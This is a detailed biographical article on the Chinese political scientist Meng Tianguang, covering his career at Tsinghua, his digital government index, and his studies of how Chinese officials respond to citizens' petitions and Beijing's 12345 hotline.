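# Meng Tianguang: career and research on digital governance at Tsinghua University

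## Education, academic career and present posts

Meng Tianguang (孟天广) is a Chinese political scientist and a tenured professor in the Department of Political Science at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He studies how Chinese governments gather information and respond to citizens, and how digital technology and artificial intelligence change both. His family name is Meng, and English-language journals list him as Tianguang Meng. He is easy to confuse with Meng Qingguo, another Tsinghua professor, who works on e-government.

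Meng mainly studies digital governance, meaning how governments use data and digital technology to make decisions, deliver services and deal with citizens, and the rules for that use. Many of his methods come from computational social science, the study of society using large datasets, algorithms and simulation. He also uses surveys and experiments.

Readers outside China are most likely to encounter his work in journal articles. He has published, usually with co-authors, in *Comparative Political Studies* (2017), *Governance* (2019), *World Development* (2021) and *The China Quarterly* (2026). In China, he has edited textbooks on AI in government (2023) and computational political science (2026), and he helps run a national committee that prepares standards for online platforms.

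### Education

Meng earned both his degrees at Peking University's School of Government. According to his current staff page, Tsinghua University's *Meng Tianguang*, he studied for a BA in political science from September 2003 to July 2007 and went straight on to a PhD in comparative politics and Chinese politics, which he finished in July 2013. Peking University gave his thesis its outstanding dissertation award that year.

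Meng did part of his doctoral training at Harvard University's Department of Government, under a joint programme. Tsinghua has published two starting dates for his time there. His staff page and the political science department's CV for him, *Dr. Tianguang MENG, Professor*, give August 2011, while an older Tsinghua CV, *Meng Tianguang*, gives January 2011. All three give September 2012 as the end date. August is the safer starting date, since it appears in both of the more recent documents and matches the start of an American academic year.

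His publications from these years have little to do with the internet. In 2011 and 2012 he wrote about social capital and civic participation, social trust in China between 1990 and 2010, whether people thought rewards were distributed fairly, and trust in county governments. The older CV lists welfare, distribution and local political economy among his interests. The current list still includes distribution, and now also "Digital and AI politics".

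### From postdoctoral fellow to tenured professor

Meng moved to Tsinghua in the month he finished his doctorate and has stayed in the same department ever since.

| Post at Tsinghua | Period |
|---|---|
| Postdoctoral fellow | July 2013 – October 2015 |
| Assistant professor | December 2015 – September 2016 |
| Associate professor | October 2016 – December 2019 |
| Tenured associate professor | December 2019 – December 2022 |
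| Tenured professor | since December 2022 |

Meng turned to digital material during his postdoctoral fellowship. In May 2014, according to the department's news list, Tsinghua University's *学术论文* ("academic papers"), he and his colleague Su Yusong lectured to the psychology department on big-data political science. That year he also began a project on how governments handle online public opinion, with a youth grant from the Beijing Natural Science Foundation. In 2015 he published an article with Guo Fenglin on big-data political science as a field, and another with Li Feng on citizens' appeals to government through a national online platform.

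The department's CV also lists, under international exchanges, an affiliation with the School of Global Policy and Strategy at the University of California, San Diego, from 2013 to 2015. This was probably a visiting affiliation or a series of stays, not a separate full-time job, because the dates overlap almost entirely with his Tsinghua fellowship and the department reported three talks he gave in China in the second half of May 2014.

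"Tenured" in Meng's later titles translates the Chinese 长聘, literally "long-term appointment". Tsinghua has associate professors with and without tenure, so his list of posts has two entries at what looks like one rank. Tsinghua University's staff page *刘瑜* (Liu Yu), for a colleague in his department, lists the same steps: associate professor from 2010, tenured associate professor from 2018 and tenured professor from June 2026. Meng spent about three years at each associate professor stage, while Liu spent more than seven years at the first and more than eight at the second. Meng went from a new doctorate to a full professorship in less than ten years, which is quick by that comparison, though one colleague doesn't establish a norm and careers differ for many reasons.

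His research funding grew over the same period. The National Social Science Foundation, the main state fund for the social sciences, supports large teams through its "major projects". In 2016, Meng was a lead participant in one on big data and government capability. In 2018, while still an associate professor without tenure, he was chief scientist of another, on using big data in "intelligent social governance".

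Government bodies have also been his clients and partners. In the older CV, Tsinghua University lists a 2015 study on evaluating how online public opinion is governed and a 2019 study on digital government, both commissioned by the Central Network Information Office, the national internet authority. The Beijing Petition Office, which handles residents' complaints, commissioned a "social health index" in 2018. In 2019 and 2020 he worked with the Beijing Municipal Government Service Administration on the governance of very large cities. Such ties plausibly help a researcher gain access to officials and administrative data that outsiders cannot easily reach. They also mean that some of the agencies behind his projects belong to the government whose conduct he studies, which is relevant when reading the results.

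### Offices in the School of Social Sciences

Meng became a vice dean of Tsinghua's School of Social Sciences before he became a full professor. A department notice about his 2021 article in *World Development*, Tsinghua University's *孟天广副教授于World Development发表文章* ("Associate Professor Meng Tianguang publishes in World Development"), gives his title as vice dean (副院长). An earlier line-up in Tsinghua University's *School of Social Sciences* lists him as one of three vice deans on the seven-member School Council, alongside the dean, Peng Kaiping; the secretary of the school's Communist Party committee, Ouyang Qin; and two deputy Party secretaries.

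He has since moved up within that group. The department's CV, which runs to 2025, lists him as both Party secretary and associate dean of the school. Tsinghua University's current staff page gives his office as "Chair of School Council" and omits the other two titles. The new title may well be another name for the Party secretary's post. At the university level, Qiu Yong is both secretary of the Party committee and chairperson of the University Council, according to Tsinghua University's *Current Administrators*, and the school may follow the same pattern.

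Meng had earlier been secretary of a Party branch, the basic unit below a committee, and Tsinghua gave him an award for that work in 2019. He also holds posts in several of the university's research centres, including deputy director of its laboratory for computational social science and national governance.

### Appointments outside the school

Since June 2025, Meng has been deputy chair of what the staff page calls the National Technical Committee on Platform Economy Governance. Of Meng's appointments, this is the closest to current policy. The committee, whose full Chinese name includes the word for standardisation, prepares national standards for how online platforms, such as shopping sites, should operate and how authorities should oversee them.

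The committee held its founding meeting in Beijing on 29 August 2025. According to a China Quality News report reprinted in Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *工作简报* (2025) ("work bulletin"), Deng Zhiyong, a deputy head of China's State Administration for Market Regulation, addressed the members. The stated aim was to use common standards to make market rules clearer, improve compliance among platform companies, and shift the sector from growth in size towards quality. Members approved a charter and a work plan for 2025–2026. They also considered proposals for two national standards, one on managing livestream shopping platforms and one on reporting compliance data from online trading.

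The committee's members come from the central internet, industry, police and commerce authorities, the national trade union federation, local regulators, platform companies, industry associations and universities. Digital Policy Alert's *State Administration for Market Regulation announced establishment of National Technical Committee* (2025), an entry in an English-language record of digital regulation, lists the committee under consumer protection. It is hard to judge how much power the committee will have, because China issues some national standards as binding and others as recommendations. A committee that produced only recommendations would matter much less to the companies.

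Meng's appointment is dated June, about two months before the founding meeting. The most likely explanation is that the regulator chose the officers before it convened the full committee. The news report mentions a chair and deputy chairs without naming them, so the evidence for his post comes from the staff page. The post fits his research, which includes a 2025 article with Song W. and Zhang J. on relations between the state and business in building digital capacity.

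His other outside posts are mostly academic. Since July 2020 he has been a vice president of the Chinese Political Science Association's youth committee, which is for younger scholars. In 2022 he joined a Chinese Academy of Social Sciences expert committee that evaluates China's humanities and social science journals. He has been associate editor-in-chief of the *Journal of Social Computing* since 2020, sits on the editorial boards of several Chinese public administration journals, and reviews manuscripts for American journals including the *American Political Science Review*. He also remains connected to Peking University, where he has been a research fellow of the Institute for National Governance since January 2019.

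Meng has been on the adjunct faculty of Schwarzman College, which is part of Tsinghua but separate from his school, since June 2016. Tsinghua describes the college as training future global leaders who understand both China and the world. Its programme centres on global affairs, China's development and leadership. As a specialist in Chinese politics, Meng teaches students there who may later deal with China from abroad.

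### Research honours

Meng's many honours include an American Political Science Association award, sponsored by the publisher Sage, for the best paper in comparative politics. He received it in 2017, the year after he became an associate professor, and it is the only foreign honour listed in his CV from the Tsinghua department. The Chinese Political Science Association gave him its achievement award for young political scientists in 2020, the year he joined the leadership of its youth committee.

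Meng has received two titles from the Changjiang Scholars Programme, a Ministry of Education scheme that gives selected academics national recognition. The department's CV lists him as a Changjiang Youth Scholar in 2019, the year he received tenure, and as a Changjiang Distinguished Professor, the senior title, in 2024. The staff page lists what are almost certainly the same two honours under the vaguer name "National-Level Talent Program", but dates the second to 2023.

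In 2023, Meng won the Young Achievement Award in the ninth round of the Ministry of Education's awards for research in the humanities and social sciences. He won a second prize in the tenth round, in 2026. He has also won teaching prizes from Tsinghua and the city of Beijing.

The Beijing Outstanding Young Scientist Program selected Meng in 2024. The accompanying research project runs until 2029 and covers how to build digital government and "intelligent governance" systems in very large cities.

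## Research centres and teaching in computational social science

Meng has helped run four Tsinghua research bodies whose names and subjects overlap. He still holds posts in three of them. The fourth, the Center for Data Governance, now has a different director.

| Body | Field | Meng's post | Current? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Data Governance | Public data, digital government and policy advice | Executive director (in office in 2021 and 2023) | No |
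| Computational Social Science Platform | Computational research in the social sciences | Executive director since September 2017 | Yes |
| Laboratory of Computational Social Science and National Governance | Computational research on how China is governed | Deputy director since December 2021 | Yes |
| Institute for Digital Government and Governance | Digital government, including a national index | Deputy director since October 2024 | Yes |

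### The four research bodies

The Center for Data Governance is the oldest of the four. According to Tsinghua University's *Center for Data Governance*, it opened in May 2015 and brings social scientists together with specialists in law, journalism, computer science and architecture. They study the rules for data and the use of data in governing. The Center sends policy briefs to central and local government, some about Beijing's reform of its complaints hotline. Senior officials have responded with endorsements or written instructions more than 20 times, which is good evidence that officials read the Center's work but weak evidence that its advice was right.

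Meng was the Center's executive director by 2021 and still held the post in June 2023, when he presented its latest index of digital government at a forum in Beijing, as China News Service (2023) reported. The present director is Zhang Kaiping, a Tsinghua political scientist with a Stanford doctorate in communication. Her CV of March 2026 lists her as director, and as deputy director between 2021 and 2024. Her homepage still lists her as deputy director, probably because she hasn't updated it. Meng's staff page no longer lists a post at the Center, so he most likely handed over in 2024 or later.

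Zhang and Meng also co-wrote a 2018 article on Chinese officials' beliefs about public deliberation and, with a third author, a 2023 study of "soft propaganda" in Chinese media.

Meng's longest-held current post in these bodies is executive director of the Computational Social Science Platform. The Laboratory came four years later, and Tsinghua University describes it as a national laboratory of philosophy and social sciences. It also supports work by people in the other bodies. Zhang is a faculty associate there, and it helped to fund an article on digital government that she and Meng published in 2024.

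The Institute for Digital Government and Governance has taken over at least one of the Center's main products. In a 2025 report on China's digital development, Peking University's National Engineering Laboratory for Big Data Analysis (北京大学大数据分析与应用技术国家工程实验室) credits the Institute with the digital government index that the Center created. Meng is still responsible for it.

### Scoring digital government

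Since 2020, Meng and his colleagues have scored Chinese provinces and cities on how far their governments have gone digital. He and the political scientist Zhang Xiaojin have published two book-length reports on the subject, covering 2021 and 2023; the second came out in 2025. The two also wrote an early article on computational social science in 2017. In 2022, Meng, Zhao Jinxu and Zhao Juan published an article on the theory and measurement of digital government. It covers 31 provincial-level units and 101 cities, the same numbers as the first index, so it probably uses the same round of data.

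The Center set out the method in that first index, *2020 数字政府发展指数报告* (2020) ("2020 Digital Government Development Index report"). Evaluators score each government on four dimensions:

- Organisation: whether the government has offices and leadership groups for digital work, and whether the area has industry associations for fields such as big data and AI.
- Institutions: which policies the government has issued, both on digitising its own work and on promoting the digital economy, smart cities and AI.
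- Capacity: the quality of the government's website, whether it publishes open data, which services it offers online, and which channels it gives citizens for questions and complaints.
- Effectiveness: how many people the digital services reach, how much people use them, how officials respond, and how satisfied users are.

The team collected much of the evidence by searching government websites and reading policy documents. For the fourth dimension, it also used data on app installations, follower numbers, Baidu searches, and use of the city services inside Alipay and WeChat. Its measure of responsiveness included how often local leaders replied to messages on the *People's Daily* website. Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Sina Weibo and the *People's Daily* site supplied data and technical support. The team also used the Delphi method, in which experts give and can revise their judgements over several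 rounds, and it cross-checked the data before calculating the scores.

Capacity accounts for most of the points. Zhuhai, the highest-scoring city outside the provincial capitals and other top-ranked cities, earned 34.0 of its 65.2 points for capacity. Linyi had the highest organisation score of the 68 cities in that group (8.9) but came 46th overall with 47.1 points. Capacity accounted for about half of its gap with Zhuhai. Many of the capacity indicators record only whether something exists, such as an app, a hotline or an online complaints page, so a city can score well on them without solving many problems.

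Shanghai ranked first among the provincial-level units, with 76.7 points, followed by Zhejiang (74.5) and Beijing (71.6). Qinghai came last with 39.6. The east was generally ahead, while results in the west were mixed. Sichuan and Guizhou ranked fifth and seventh, but Tibet, Yunnan, Xinjiang and Qinghai took the last four places. Among cities, Shenzhen, Hangzhou, Guangzhou and Ningbo led.

All 31 provincial-level governments had accounts on Weibo and WeChat, but only 17 had an open data platform. Hainan tied with Sichuan for first place on capacity but finished 13th overall in the rankings. Shanghai's digital services had the widest reach, at more than twice the provincial average, but the Center named Shanghai among the places where responsiveness lagged. By June 2020, the 101 cities had issued 317 policies to promote areas such as the digital economy and smart cities, compared with 175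 on digitising government itself.

The Center's tiers for governments deserve less weight than its scores. It placed Guangdong (70.1) and Shandong (65.4) one tier lower than its own cut-offs require. It sorted cities by rank instead of fixed cut-offs, so 36 of the 101 would be in the bottom "catching-up" tier no matter how good their services became.

Zhang, Zhao and Meng (2024), in *Governing China in Digit*, used the same four dimensions to examine why some of the 101 cities do better than others. They found that cities generally had the organisations and policies in place but differed greatly in capacity and effectiveness, with most inland cities far behind the coast. Bigger cities tended to be more digitally advanced, as did cities with a smaller share of government employees and those with more business activity per official. They also distinguish cities where government and society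 both contribute to digitisation from cities where government drives it. These correlations don't establish causation, since a prosperous city may have both more companies and more money for digital services.

By the 2022 edition, the index covered 333 prefecture-level cities as well as the 31 provincial-level units. Shanghai was still first, ahead of Beijing, Zhejiang and Guangdong. Presenting the results, Meng said that digital government had improved every year and that central and western provinces were rising quickly, China News Service reported. Some of that rise is surely real, but governments can also raise their scores by building whatever the index counts, and one of the index's stated purposes is to spread leading cities' practices to the rest.

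The satisfaction measure is the weakest part of the method. In 2020 the team relied on evidence such as ratings for government apps and likes on government videos on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. App ratings come only from people who chose to use the app, so they leave out residents who gave up on the service or never had a smartphone. Those residents may be the people digital government serves worst. A survey of a random sample of residents would get closer to what the Center wants to know. The index also has no separate measure of harm, such as wrongly refused applications or misuse of personal data, although it includes checks for data security policies and privacy features on websites.

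State research grants paid for the index, and the Center wanted it to guide policy and supply evidence for telling the "Digital China" story abroad. Some of the companies that provided data also run the platforms whose use the team measured. These interests are a reason to want outside checks on the scores, though they don't make the scores wrong.

Other evaluators have made different choices. For a 2024 assessment described in the magazine *数字经济* (2025) ("Digital Economy"), the China Software Testing Center scored 64 local governments using eight dimensions and 58 detailed indicators. Transparency and the use of data were separate dimensions. A government's rank in any such assessment depends partly on these choices.

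Meng's digital government index is now one of 31 specialised indexes that the Peking University laboratory combines to measure the "digital ecology" of each province and major city. The others include measures of government cloud computing, environmental management and rural governance. The laboratory gives more weight to measures that vary more between places, so the influence of Meng's index depends partly on how much its scores differ between provinces.

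The Center has also published a casebook of digital projects from across China, with examples up to 2021 and a comment on each. One entry covers a platform for tracking electric bicycles in Inner Mongolia, which collected data on two million of them. The entry reports that the accident rate fell 32.4% from the year before but gives no comparison with places that lacked the platform. The Center's comment is full of praise. The casebook is much more useful for learning what local governments were trying than for judging whether it worked.

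### Teaching computational social science

Meng and his colleagues have built a teaching programme at Tsinghua around the same methods. It combines the social sciences with data science and computing. Meng co-led the project, which won a first prize in the university's teaching awards in 2025. Tsinghua credits it with new ways of training students and with the creation of the China Computational Social Science Alliance. The alliance existed by June 2023, when it and the Center for Data Governance organised the forum at which Meng presented the index.

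He also took part in a project that reformed the school's professional graduate degrees to bring teaching closer to industry practice. It won a second prize that year. Beijing's city government gave him a first prize for teaching in 2022 and again in 2026.

In *重访计算社会科学* (2022) ("Revisiting computational social science"), Yan Yu, Fang Lumin and Meng list the field's four main methods:

- Automated information extraction, which finds patterns in text, images, sound and video.
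- Social network analysis, which studies the links between people or organisations.
- The study of complex social systems, in which many actors affect one another.
- Simulation, in which researchers build a virtual society, change its conditions and watch what follows.

The article contrasts two kinds of data. Survey researchers design their data by choosing the questions and the sample. Computational researchers more often use search records, purchases or social media posts that people produced for other reasons. Early work in the field often went no further than finding correlations in such data. Yan, Fang and Meng think the field is now returning to theory and to questions of cause and effect.

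They describe found data as close to a record of the whole population, which is somewhat too optimistic. Not everyone posts online, and those who do may avoid sensitive subjects. In China, censors also remove some posts before researchers can collect them. A very large dataset can therefore be less representative than a small survey with a good sample.

Meng and his co-authors also want China to recognise computational social science as a discipline. They call for shared national data facilities, a revised official list of disciplines, new laboratories and joint training across departments. Meng was then deputy director of one such laboratory, so he had an institutional as well as an academic interest in the outcome.

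### Computational political science

Computational political science (计算政治学) is the part of this field closest to Meng's training. In 2015 he wrote about "big-data political science". By May 2024 he was using the newer name in a piece on how other disciplines were changing the study of politics. He developed the idea in articles published in 2025 and 2026, and then edited a textbook, *Introduction to Computational Political Science* (2026).

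Meng gives the term two meanings. The first is the computation of politics, which means using computers to study political life, for example by sorting thousands of policy documents by subject or tracing how a complaint spreads online. The second is the politics of computation, which concerns how algorithms and data affect power, participation and government. On this view, a political scientist who doesn't write code could still work in the field by studying who controls an algorithm that officials rely on.

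Both meanings have roots in the 2022 article, in which Yan, Fang and Meng argued that politics had become easier to compute for two reasons. Policy texts, online comments, news photographs and videos gave researchers a great deal of new material. Digital technology had also created new political activity to study, such as online participation and digital government, and this activity generates its own data.

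Putting both under one name is useful because people who build such tools and people who study their effects can learn a lot from each other. But it also makes the field very broad. Text analysis and the study of who controls algorithms require different skills, and a student could become good at one while learning little of the other.

### Language models as research tools

Meng also promotes large language models, the technology behind chatbots, as tools for social scientists. In 2025 he edited *Building AI Scientists*, a practical handbook on using ChatGPT and its Chinese rival DeepSeek. "Using AI to Study AI", published in *China Social Sciences Daily* on 4 February 2026, took up the same theme. ChatGPT and DeepSeek have both changed a good deal since 2025, so parts of the handbook may be out of date.

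His most specific proposal is a 2026 article with Su Yuxuan in Fudan University's social science journal, about using language models to classify historical political texts. Their method first turns the sources into records with consistent fields, such as the date, the author and the event. A model then labels each record with a category, such as a type of political decision. Research assistants have traditionally done this by hand, which limits how many documents a project can cover.

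A model can label far more documents than human coders can, but historical texts are difficult because political words change their meaning over time. A model trained mostly on recent writing may interpret an old term in its modern sense and repeat the mistake across the whole archive, whereas several human coders would probably make different mistakes. Researchers usually check the model's labels by having people label a sample without seeing them, then measuring how often the two agree. They also need to record which model and instructions they used, because a later version may label the same text differently.

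## Research on how Chinese governments respond to citizens

Meng became known for research on government responsiveness, meaning how far officials answer citizens' demands or change policy because of them. He came to the subject through opinion surveys of citizens. This work includes his early articles on fairness and on trust in county governments, and Tsinghua University lists a broader 2014 article on measuring political trust in China. In 2024, he, Jin S. and Hu Y. published an article in *Public Opinion Quarterly* on how economic inequality might undermine that trust. Surveys reach people who never contact an official, but Chinese respondents have an obvious reason to give a safe answer when asked whether they trust the government. A single survey also rarely shows which of two linked attitudes came first.

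His 2022 book, *Process-Oriented State Governance*, is about "government quality", which concerns how a government treats people as well as what it delivers. Jin Weiling and Meng (2021) divide the idea into four parts: whether government is representative, impartial, responsive and clean. Using a 2015 survey on urban governance, they found that people who had taken part in politics outside official channels rated government quality lower. Among people who identified more strongly with the political system, those who had taken part through official channels rated it higher. The first result may partly reflect reverse causation, since people whom officials have treated badly are more likely to go outside official channels.

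### Experiments with officials

Meng, Pan and Yang (2017) surveyed 1,377 provincial and city leaders for *Conditional Receptivity to Citizen Participation*. They wanted to learn whether leaders were willing to let citizens' suggestions shape policy, which the researchers call "receptivity", and whether it mattered if the suggestions came through formal institutions or over the internet. Jennifer Pan, a Stanford professor, studies political communication and digital media under authoritarian governments. Yang Ping, like Meng, earned his doctorate at Peking University.

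Few officials would openly tell a researcher that they ignore the public, so the team used a list experiment, in which researchers randomly split respondents into groups and ask only how many statements on a short list apply. One group reads ordinary statements, and another reads the same list plus a sensitive statement. If the first group averaged 1.6 and the second 2.1, about half of the second group must have counted the sensitive statement (2.1 − 1.6 = 0.5). Nobody can tell which individuals counted it, so answering honestly is much safer.

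The leaders were about equally receptive to suggestions from formal institutions and from the internet, which the researchers hadn't expected. However, leaders who saw relations between the state and citizens as antagonistic were less receptive than other leaders to suggestions from the internet, but just as receptive to those from formal institutions.

That last step needs some caution because the researchers randomised the lists but not the leaders' outlook, and leaders who perceive antagonism may differ in other ways, such as governing more troubled places. List experiments also give imprecise estimates, especially for subgroups, and this one measured leaders' willingness rather than their behaviour. Chen, Pan and Xu (2016) tested behaviour directly in a field experiment on 2,103 county governments and found that threats of collective action made them more responsive.

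In Meng's other large survey, officials made a hypothetical budget decision. In *转型中国的公民意见与地方财政决策* ("Citizens' opinions and local fiscal decisions in transitional China"), Meng, Yang and Su (2015) report on 3,059 officials in 26 cities, who filled in anonymous paper questionnaires between May and November 2013. Each official imagined being the Communist Party secretary of an average county with rising revenue, and chose whether to spend more on economic development, more on welfare, or the same on both. A control group read only this scenario, while the others also read what the county's superiors or residents wanted.

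| What officials read | Chose more for the economy | Chose more for welfare |
|---|---|---|
| No message | about 42% | about 30.5% |
| Superiors want growth | 48.8% | 26.4% |
| Superiors want welfare | 46.8% | 30.2% |
| Residents want growth | 48.1% | 27.9% |
| Residents want welfare | 42.5% | 32.6% |

Only the two messages in favour of growth had a statistically significant effect. The one from residents influenced officials almost as much as the one from superiors (6.4 percentage points against 6.9), which is surprising in a system where superiors decide promotions. Residents' requests for welfare had almost no effect. Meng, Yang and Su call this "selective responsiveness". They think officials listened on growth because it had been a prominent issue for decades and officials already wanted it, partly because their evaluations rewarded it.

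Meng and Su (2021), published in *World Development*, used what is evidently the same survey to study how officials respond when superiors and citizens want different things. The sizes of the groups in the 2015 article suggest that each official outside the control group read one message from superiors and one from residents, so the two could conflict. Officials tended to follow superiors who wanted economic investment but might ignore those who wanted welfare. Citizens' views had a limited but significant effect even when superiors disagreed with them. The officials' own policy preferences mattered a great deal.

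Probably few of the officials were just giving safe answers, because the safest answer would have been to obey superiors on welfare as well as growth. A bigger problem is that most were imagining a job far above their own. Only 3% held a rank as high as a county Party secretary's, and 63% were deputy section heads or below. The researchers also filled quotas with the help of local governments and Party schools instead of drawing a random sample. The experiment is good evidence that the messages changed these officials' choices on paper, but much weaker evidence about real county budgets in 2013, let alone today.

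Officials may be less selective when all they have to do is reply. Zheng Bingdao studied 8,928 posts on a government question forum in Chongqing and found a high reply rate, with no marked preference for some issues over others. Posts did better if they made a clear demand, attracted attention or affected many people. This doesn't really contradict Meng and Su, since replying takes far fewer resources than granting a share of the budget.

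### A national petition forum and welfare policy

An online petition forum is a website where citizens post complaints or requests to local leaders, and officials may reply in public. The Local Leader Message Board, which the *People's Daily* website launched in 2008, was the largest in China when Meng studied it. It has boards for the Party and government heads of every province, city and county, and people can post anonymously. For *From Internet to Social Safety Net* (2019), Jiang Junyan, Meng and Zhang Qing collected more than 900,000 petitions from the site, about 60% of which had received a reply. Jiang was then at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, and Zhang was a doctoral student in economics at Columbia University.

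They wanted to know who used the forum and whether it changed policy. Two assistants labelled a random sample of 3,500 petitions by subject and location, and the researchers used a statistical method to estimate the make-up of the whole collection from those labels. Property was the largest category (21%), followed by employment (11%), the neighbourhood environment (10%), and land seizures and demolition (9%). About 32% of petitions came from rural areas and 13% from towns and suburbs. Rural residents were over-represented, since they made up only about a quarter of China's internet users, but most petitions came from cities. Meng had made a stronger claim in 2017. According to *From Internet to Safety Net* (2017), a University of International Business and Economics notice for a talk he gave there, rural residents and other underprivileged groups were the forum's predominant users. The published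 figures don't support that for rural residents.

To measure policy, the team used more than 4,400 annual work reports, in which city and provincial governments set out their plans. A topic model, a program that finds words that tend to appear together, estimated how much of each report was about social welfare. The average was about 8%. The researchers then estimated this equation for 299 cities between 2008 and 2013:

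$$\Delta W_{i,t+1} = \delta \log P_{it} + \beta X_{it} + \varphi_i + \tau_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $P_{it}$ is the number of petitions about city $i$ in year $t$, and $\Delta W_{i,t+1}$ is the change in welfare's share of the next year's report. The terms $\varphi_i$ and $\tau_t$ account for fixed differences between cities and changes common to all cities in a year. $X_{it}$ covers other possible influences, including protests, the local economy and the leaders' careers, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ covers whatever remains. The main coefficient, $\delta$, is the effect of petitions.

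A one-standard-deviation rise in petitions, about 155 more for a typical city, was associated with a rise of 0.48 percentage points in the share of the report devoted to welfare. Nearly all of this increase came from rural petitions about money, such as low-income aid and compensation for land. Petitions about traffic or public safety had no detectable effect on welfare's share. This pattern is consistent with officials considering the content of petitions as well as their number.

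Petitions and welfare policy might still have a common cause, such as growing public demand for welfare. To address this, Jiang and colleagues used an instrumental variable, something that should affect policy only by changing the number of petitions. Their instrument was the average number of urban petitions on non-financial matters in the other cities of the same province. When the forum becomes popular in a province, people there post more about everything, but traffic complaints in one city shouldn't make officials in a neighbouring city more concerned about rural poverty. The estimated effect of rural petitions about money hardly changed (0.0075 with the instrument, 0.0073 without it).

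The instrument would be invalid if provincial leaders promoted the forum and welfare at the same time. The team found no statistically significant link between the two, but it had only 144 observations for this check and could easily have missed one.

The researchers also tested whether governments' actions matched their work reports, using *dibao*, a cash programme for the poor that local governments have considerable freedom to run. In the instrumental-variable estimates, a one-standard-deviation rise in rural money petitions increased the number of people covered by rural *dibao* by about a seventh of a standard deviation, and spending on it by about a fifth. These petitions had no detectable effect on urban *dibao*, which makes a general shift towards welfare a less likely explanation. But the total number of petitions had no significant effect on growth in overall social, medical, education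 or science spending. The published claim is therefore narrower than the one in the abstract for Meng's 2017 talk, which included fiscal spending among the effects.

Moderation limits what the data can show. Staff check each petition before it appears. One manager told the researchers that staff usually block only vulgar language and explicit criticism of top leaders, and that 99.9% of petitions appear exactly as written. The manager had an interest in saying so, and the figure can't include people who never posted because they feared trouble. Still, staff at the *People's Daily* site have less reason than a city government to hide complaints about that city. The study therefore provides fairly strong evidence about everyday grievances but almost none about demands for political change.

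This study is in some tension with the 2013 survey, in which officials ignored residents who wanted welfare. Officials probably face more pressure from the forum than from a line in a questionnaire, because its petitions are specific and public, and their superiors can read them. In interviews between 2013 and 2017, the team learned that most local governments had offices that monitored such sites and sent leaders regular summaries. Granting *dibao* is also cheaper than moving the whole budget from growth to welfare.

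### Beijing's swift response reform

Residents of Chinese cities send complaints and requests to government through the 12345 hotline, a telephone and online service. Beijing rebuilt much of its local administration around it. In *北京党建引领接诉即办改革报告* (2021) ("Report on Beijing's Party-led swift response reform"), Beijing's city government describes three stages. First, subdistricts and townships, the lowest level of government, gained the power to "whistle" for city and district departments, which then had to "report" and help. Swift response (接诉即办) then applied the same idea to residents' complaints. Finally, the city moved towards "proactive governance", using complaints to find common problems before more people call.

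A complaint now goes through roughly these steps:

1. A resident contacts the hotline.
2. Hotline staff turn the complaint into a work order, which names a responsible office and sets a deadline. Wang Zhongqi (2022), who studied hotlines in several Chinese cities, sees this assignment of responsibility as the main reason they work.
3. The office contacts the resident and deals with the problem, calling in other departments if it lacks the necessary powers.
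4. The city phones residents to ask whether the office contacted them, whether it solved the problem and whether they are satisfied.
5. The city ranks offices on the results, and their leaders answer to superiors for poor performance.

Other cities followed. According to 中国城市报 (2026) ("China City News"), the central government issued guidance in 2020 that sped up the merging of separate hotlines, and in 2025 it called for higher standards. Quality still varies, and Zhang Xiaojin, Meng's co-author on the digital government index, told Zheng Xinyu (2026) of the same newspaper that many cities still do little more than take calls and pass them on.

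Meng published three articles on the Beijing reform in 2021. One, with Huang Zhongbin and Zhang Xiaojin, is about the hotline's role in governing a very large city. Another, with Zhao Jinxu and Zheng Zhaoyou, treats the "whistle" reform as a policy experiment and examines whether changing relations between departments and local offices makes government more responsive. In the third, *官员晋升激励会影响政府回应性么?* ("Do officials' promotion incentives affect government responsiveness?"), Zhao and Meng (2021) examine whether ambitious officials respond better.

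They started with 1.725 million calls from 2018 and the city's 281,000 follow-up calls, and analysed more than 100,000 cases that subdistricts and townships had handled. They combined these with data on the careers of local Party secretaries, using age, special postings and career path as signs of promotion prospects. They also distinguished procedural responses, which are quick and include contact with the caller, from substantive responses, which solve the problem and leave the caller satisfied.

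Subdistrict offices whose Party secretary also held a district post, a sign of good promotion prospects, closed cases faster and were more likely to contact the caller, but they were not significantly more likely to solve the problem. Subdistricts with younger secretaries, who have more years left to be promoted, solved a smaller share of problems. From their fieldwork, Zhao and Meng concluded that subdistrict offices often lacked the legal powers, staff and equipment to solve problems, so ambitious secretaries concentrated on finishing the paperwork on time. District governments have more of all three, and district secretaries' careers were more closely linked to whether problems were solved.

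This is some of the most useful evidence in Meng's work because it shows how an office can look responsive without helping much. The district results are less reliable than the subdistrict ones because Beijing has only 16 districts. Each type of career path covers five or six people, so one unusual district could make a large difference. The data also come from 2018, the reform's first year. In response to later rankings, offices may have solved more problems or learned how to score better.

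Zhao and Meng acknowledged that they had studied one city over one year. In 2025, Yan Yu, Zheng Y. and Meng compared Beijing's hotline with New York City's in the *Journal of Comparative Policy Analysis*, examining collaboration between levels of government and between agencies. Such a comparison can show how each city gets its offices to work together, but it can't easily show which arrangement is better because the cities differ in many ways. For example, New York's mayor faces voters, while Beijing's leaders answer mainly to their superiors.

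In a 2021 article in the *Journal of Contemporary China*, Zheng Siyao and Meng examined the relationship between government responsiveness and protest. Responsiveness could plausibly reduce protest or encourage it. An office that recovers a worker's unpaid wages removes a reason to protest, but a polite reply that leaves the wages unpaid keeps that reason in place and may convince the worker that official channels are useless. Even a real solution could encourage protest if it came only after people protested, since others would learn that protest works. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know what people did after the government answered them, which Beijing's follow-up calls don't cover.

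## Writing on artificial intelligence and digital government

Meng's writing on technology in government began with digital tools in general and has increasingly turned to AI. He has written about what these tools do for officials and citizens, how the public sees them, and how they change government organisations. He has also studied the companies that help governments go digital.

### Strengthening the state and empowering citizens

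In a 2021 article on the digital transformation of government, Meng argued that technology drives the transformation both by making the state more capable (*jishu funeng*, 技术赋能) and by giving citizens more power (*jishu fuquan*, 技术赋权). The Chinese terms differ by one character, and English translations often obscure the distinction by using "empowerment" for either.

A city that uses software to sort a million complaints by subject and district becomes more capable. If it also publishes the complaints and shows which ones officials ignored, it gives residents some power over those officials. The Local Leader Message Board does both to some extent, since it gives petitioners a public audience and lets senior officials monitor their subordinates. But citizens gain only limited power, because officials still decide what to do about a complaint, and Meng's 2013 survey experiment suggests that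 they listen selectively.

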